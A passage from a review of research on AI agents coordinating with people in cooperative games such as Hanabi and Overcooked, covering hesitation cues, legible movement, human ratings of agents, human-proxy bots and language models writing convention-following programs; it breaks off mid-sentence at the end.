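Another difference is that Hayler and colleagues' models had to write each program in one go, whereas Chirra and colleagues' could test and revise theirs. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its programs in one go, it still beat the best trained method in nine of ten game settings. On Test-Time Simple, it averaged 119 without revision and 155 with it. The newer model therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and revision adds to it. The games may also account for some of it, because the cat-and-dog game ends after one guess, while a pair of cooks has 400 steps to notice and fix a misunderstanding.

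More capable models don't necessarily write programs that work well with strangers. Chirra and colleagues repeated the OvercookedV2 experiments without the warning against private conventions, and told the models to maximise only the self-play score. More capable models wrote programs that scored higher when paired with themselves, but their scores fell further when they were paired with programs from other runs.

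## Which cues carry over between people and learned agents?

A person who works with a program on a shared task knows nothing about how it learned to play. But people have a lifetime of practice in reading one another, and they reveal their own intentions without meaning to when they hesitate, look at what they want, or start moving toward it. An agent could use these cues if it could interpret them.

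### Hesitation

If a Hanabi player draws a card and a teammate instantly gives a hint about it, the player will probably interpret the hint differently than if it had come after a long pause. Eger and Gruss (2019) use this example in *Wait a Second* to argue that people rely on timing, consciously or not.

Some agents that learn nothing from hints were built to test how much timing could convey. A Hanabi competition at the time allowed 40 milliseconds per turn, so the agents divide each turn into ten 4-millisecond slots. Each of the partner's five cards has one slot for playing it and one for discarding it. For instance, a delay of about 8 milliseconds means "play your third card". On each turn, an agent looks up the move signaled by its partner's last delay, chooses a move for the partner, and waits for the matching slot before acting.

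The basic version averaged 19.4 points over 10,000 games. It often lost a life when both players held the same playable card and each signalled the other to play it. A more careful version gives an arbitrary hint instead of playing a card straight after its partner has played one, and it averaged 23.2.

Both versions must be able to measure the delays. When Eger and Gruss cut the turn to 10 milliseconds, 47% of the messages went wrong, up from 1.5%. The averages fell to 5.1 for the basic version and 10.5 for the careful one.

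These delays are purely conventional and far too short for a person to follow. Human hesitation is vaguer but closer to a grounded cue, because most people take longer over a hard choice than an obvious one, whoever they are playing with. However, Eger and Gruss mention that Sato and colleagues (2018) found people's thinking times informative but couldn't use them to raise an agent's score.

Agents can also hesitate in a way that people might read. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi agents waited longer before a move when they were less certain which move was best. The researchers added the pauses partly to hide which players were programs and partly because some agents needed more computing time than others. But because the pauses grew with uncertainty, an attentive partner could also use them to judge how certain the agent was.

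### Revealing movements

A person can also reveal a goal by the route they take. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) describes a distinction that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew for robots in 2013. A legible movement shows the robot's intention, while a predictable one matches what the observer expects. Dragan and colleagues argued that the two can conflict, and that legibility matters more when a robot works closely with a person.

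A movement can be legible without making the route longer. In an invented kitchen, the onions are four squares to the right of a cook and two squares up, and the plates are four to the right and two down. The cook wants an onion. Walking right first is as short as walking up first, but the first four steps would suit either goal, so a partner learns nothing from them about which one the cook has. If the cook goes up first, the inverse-planning formula described earlier gives a belief in "onions" of 0.88 after one step, starting from even odds and with β at 1. With β at 0.25, for a partner who expects clumsy movement, the belief is 0.62. The cue is grounded because a step up would be a detour for anyone fetching a plate.

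In open space, making a goal obvious may require a longer route, which might puzzle a partner who already knows the goal.

Gaze could reveal a goal even before anyone moves. The closest test described so far is MATE, whose agents lost their advantage in the card-matching game when they no longer received their partner's attention map. However, that map came from another network, whose training had tied the map to the objects that mattered. People also look at things they don't intend to use, so their gaze would probably be a less reliable cue.

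### What people make of an agent's hints

People read programs much as they read one another, and some early Hanabi agents were designed to use this. *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent based on implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a remark suggests beyond what it states. The agent chose hints based on what they would imply to its partner. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of the people who played with it thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% for a baseline agent. The study collected 246 completed surveys.

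*Implicature in Interaction* (2025), a study of implied meaning in conversations with language models, cites this as evidence that implicature also improves coordination. The support for that claim is weaker. Siu and colleagues report that the mistaken identity was the survey's only significant result, and that the agent averaged about 15 points with people, the same as an older agent that also chose hints by intention. The human games with Full, Intentional and Outer provide better evidence. In those games, people's plays failed much less often with the two programs that chose hints to prompt an action.

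Unlike those agents, the two that Hu and colleagues tested in their 2020 paper on other-play learned by trial and error. Their partners were 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the other-play agent and one with the self-play agent, and half played with the other-play agent first. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

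People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had already scored. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

With people, the self-play agent scored more than six points below the other-play agent, a gap that was hard to predict from their scores with other programs. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, about a point below the 22 or so that other-play agents averaged with one another.

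### Same score, different opinion

Even the better of those two agents wasn't a popular partner. In their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program that crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents. The participants didn't know which was which. Their scores with the two didn't differ measurably, but they preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about which was the better partner. They trusted it more, understood it better, and felt that it understood them better.

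The 19 more experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Experts have more expectations about how a partner should play, so a strange partner violates more of them. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people found the agent less mentally demanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

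Siu and colleagues also suggest that experts couldn't use their knowledge with the other-play agent, because experience was significantly correlated with score only in SmartBot's games. But the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to show that experience helped more with one agent than the other.

Learned agents fared better in a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). In it, 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn at random from a set of eight. After playing with each agent, participants rated its teamwork, including how well they understood its intentions and how well it seemed to understand theirs. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to learned agents in general.

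The other-play agent again received a low rating. The paper calls its rating comparable to SmartBot's and presents this as support for the 2021 result, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. The evidence against other-play is therefore less consistent than it seems, at least when SmartBot is the alternative.

An agent's average score in games with agents built by other methods also did not correlate significantly with how people rated teamwork, excluding one agent that moved at random. The other-play agent had the highest average of the eight in these games, at 16.4 points, while the three off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8.

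The score that people achieved with an agent correlated with their rating of it at only 0.20 when the random agent is left out, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other programs predicts people's opinion of it better than the human team's score does, but neither of the two comparisons they rely on is strong. With the random agent included, self-play scores correlate with ratings at 0.45 and human-team scores at 0.35. Without it, the self-play correlation falls to 0.17, below the 0.20 for human teams. Cross-play scores between runs of the same method have a slightly higher correlation without the random agent, at 0.23, but they cover only the five learned agents, three of which are levels of one method.

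The participants could also press a button to flag a partner's move as questionable. Of the plays they flagged, 43% were ones that the agent's own information had already ruled out. Of the discards they flagged, 13% were of cards known to be playable. People can see that these moves are wasteful without knowing any convention.

These blunders may do harm beyond losing the card. In a finesse, a player has to trust that a hint that looks like a mistake has a purpose. Someone who has watched an agent throw away playable cards has good reason to think its next odd hint is another mistake.

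### Bots made from human games

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use human-proxy bots instead. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made four of them from games on hanab.live, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They trained each bot in two stages:

1. A network learns to imitate people by predicting the next move in recorded games. The collection contains 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games.
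2. The network then plays with itself and learns from the score, but with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation.

In the second stage, training minimises

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(imitation ‖ bot)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the social-influence formula, and λ sets how closely the bot must stick to human habits. Imitation alone produces fragile players. Two-player imitators lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of their self-play games, while the finished bots did so in at most 0.1%.

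To check that the bots still played like people, the researchers tested them on human games held out of training. The two-player bots' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, and their top four choices included it 95% of the time. The bots were also close to people in how often they gave hints and how much information they had about the cards they played.

The researchers keep the bots on a server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants register in advance and get 1,000 games. They can also try to predict people's moves in unseen games. In this table of two-player results, lower prediction error is better, and a game that ends on the third lost life scores zero.

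| Agent | Average score with the bots | Error in predicting people's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Trained by reward with an imitator as its partner | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation of 1,858 public games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The agent that predicts people best is by far the worst partner. It learned what people do in positions that people reach, but its own mistakes soon lead it to positions they don't reach. The off-belief agent is the best partner, although it was trained without any human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged only 5.43 points, which rose to 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions.

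### Agreement between runs is not agreement with people

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested newer agents with the challenge's two-player bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot. Members of the Hanabi community wrote that bot to follow the H-group conventions, the system hanab.live players use, and Chirra and colleagues set it to use only level 1. The last row of the table shows the bots' scores when they play with copies of themselves.

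| Agent | Challenge bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy training | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief, level 6 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The bots themselves | 23.80 | 21.05 |

High-entropy agents from separate runs play together almost as well as copies of one agent, but they do no better with the challenge bots than ordinary self-play agents. Their scores with those bots hardly vary from run to run, while self-play agents' scores vary a lot. High-entropy training evidently leads every run to nearly the same way of playing, one that doesn't suit people's conventions. Self-play runs differ more in how they play, so some happen to be closer to human habits than others.

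The same pattern appears in the off-belief agents. Level 6 runs agree with each other slightly more than level 4 runs do, but level 6 scores nearly five points lower with the challenge bots. The two come from different implementations, so the extra levels may not be the cause of the lower score.

An agent that coordinates well with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method may therefore still coordinate poorly with people. A method can remove every arbitrary difference between its own runs and still produce agents that give cues meanings no human player uses. People on hanab.live proposed, debated and wrote down their conventions rather than deriving them from the rules of the game alone, so a newcomer has to learn them.

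### Supplying the conventions in text

Language models can learn the level 1 conventions by reading about them. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of the conventions, with worked examples, and asked the models to write programs as before.

| Model | Challenge bots, without text | Challenge bots, with text | Will-Hanabi bot, without text | Will-Hanabi bot, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
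| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.53 | 16.92 | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.60 | 17.75 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 | 17.87 | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 18.17 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

The text raised every model's score with the Will-Hanabi bot, and Fable's programs came within a point of the bot's score when it plays with itself. The programs also carried out the finesse, which trained agents had managed only with a special search procedure.

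The text made little difference with the challenge bots, and the small drops for the two Claude models could be chance. Those bots learned from players who combine level 1 with many other techniques. The page for *level 9*, for instance, describes a subtler convention: if a player sees no useful hint for the next player to give, that player has implicit permission to discard.

The models already knew something about the conventions. When Chirra and colleagues tested four of them on level 1, they earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to example positions. That knowledge may explain why Fable's programs, even without the text, did so much better than off-belief agents when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. The text may have helped mainly by showing the models how to apply rules they already partly knew.

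The programs are weaker at Hanabi itself, averaging at most 22 points in self-play, while trained networks exceed 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game implies about the hidden cards. Their hybrid method lets a recurrent network do that part. The network trains by high-entropy self-play, but it also learns to favour the move that a model's program would make in the same position:

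total loss = self-play loss − λ × average of log π(program's move | τ)

With λ at 0.2, as in the experiments, the second term adds a penalty of 0.02 if the network gives the program's move a probability of 0.9, and 0.46 if it gives it 0.1. The network can still choose a different move when it has learned a better one.

Hybrids based on GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 21.75 points with the challenge bots and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, the highest averages with either partner. The Will-Hanabi bot averages less than 21.97 when it plays with a copy of itself, presumably because the network is more skilful than the bot.

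Comparing the hybrid with plain high-entropy training shows how much the choice of convention matters. Both use the same learning algorithm, and both score above 24 points with themselves and with agents from other runs, so lack of skill can't explain why the plain agents average only 4.41 points with the Will-Hanabi bot, about 17.5 fewer than the hybrids.

### How far bots can stand in for people

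A high score with these bots is good evidence that an agent can follow the conventions of one online community, but it doesn't show whether the agent could play with people who don't know them. The members of the board-game club knew Hanabi, but nothing suggests that they had studied the H-group's system.

Level 4 off-belief agents do well with the challenge bots but very badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both follow H-group conventions. Participants in the 2025 study rated off-belief agents among the most highly, whereas a test with only the Will-Hanabi bot would suggest that these agents are hopeless partners for people. High ratings don't necessarily mean high scores, but the Will-Hanabi bot is probably much less forgiving than an ordinary person.

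People also change as they play. In the 2021 experiment, scores rose between the first and second sets of games, which suggests that participants were adapting. Some also stopped making an effort with a partner they found baffling. Siu and colleagues (2025) point out that agents trained on human games probably don't capture this loss of trust. The challenge bots use the full history of the current game, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to detect when a partner follows a different convention. But the recorded games come from people who largely shared a system, so they offer few examples of people coping with a partner who doesn't.

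The bots also learned from sequences of moves that didn't record how long each move took. So an agent can't practise reading hesitation with them, and testing an agent with them can't show whether its own timing would mislead a person.

Tests with real players suggest that skill matters too. In the 2022 study with the hesitating agents, the agents tended to do better with less experienced players, while experts did best with other experts, but each group played too few games to be sure. Dizdarević and colleagues say that only direct play with people can validate their bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their own scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. The hybrid agents would be interesting to test with people because their colour hints should make immediate sense to a regular on hanab.live, but a newcomer might take the same hint literally and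 wait for another.
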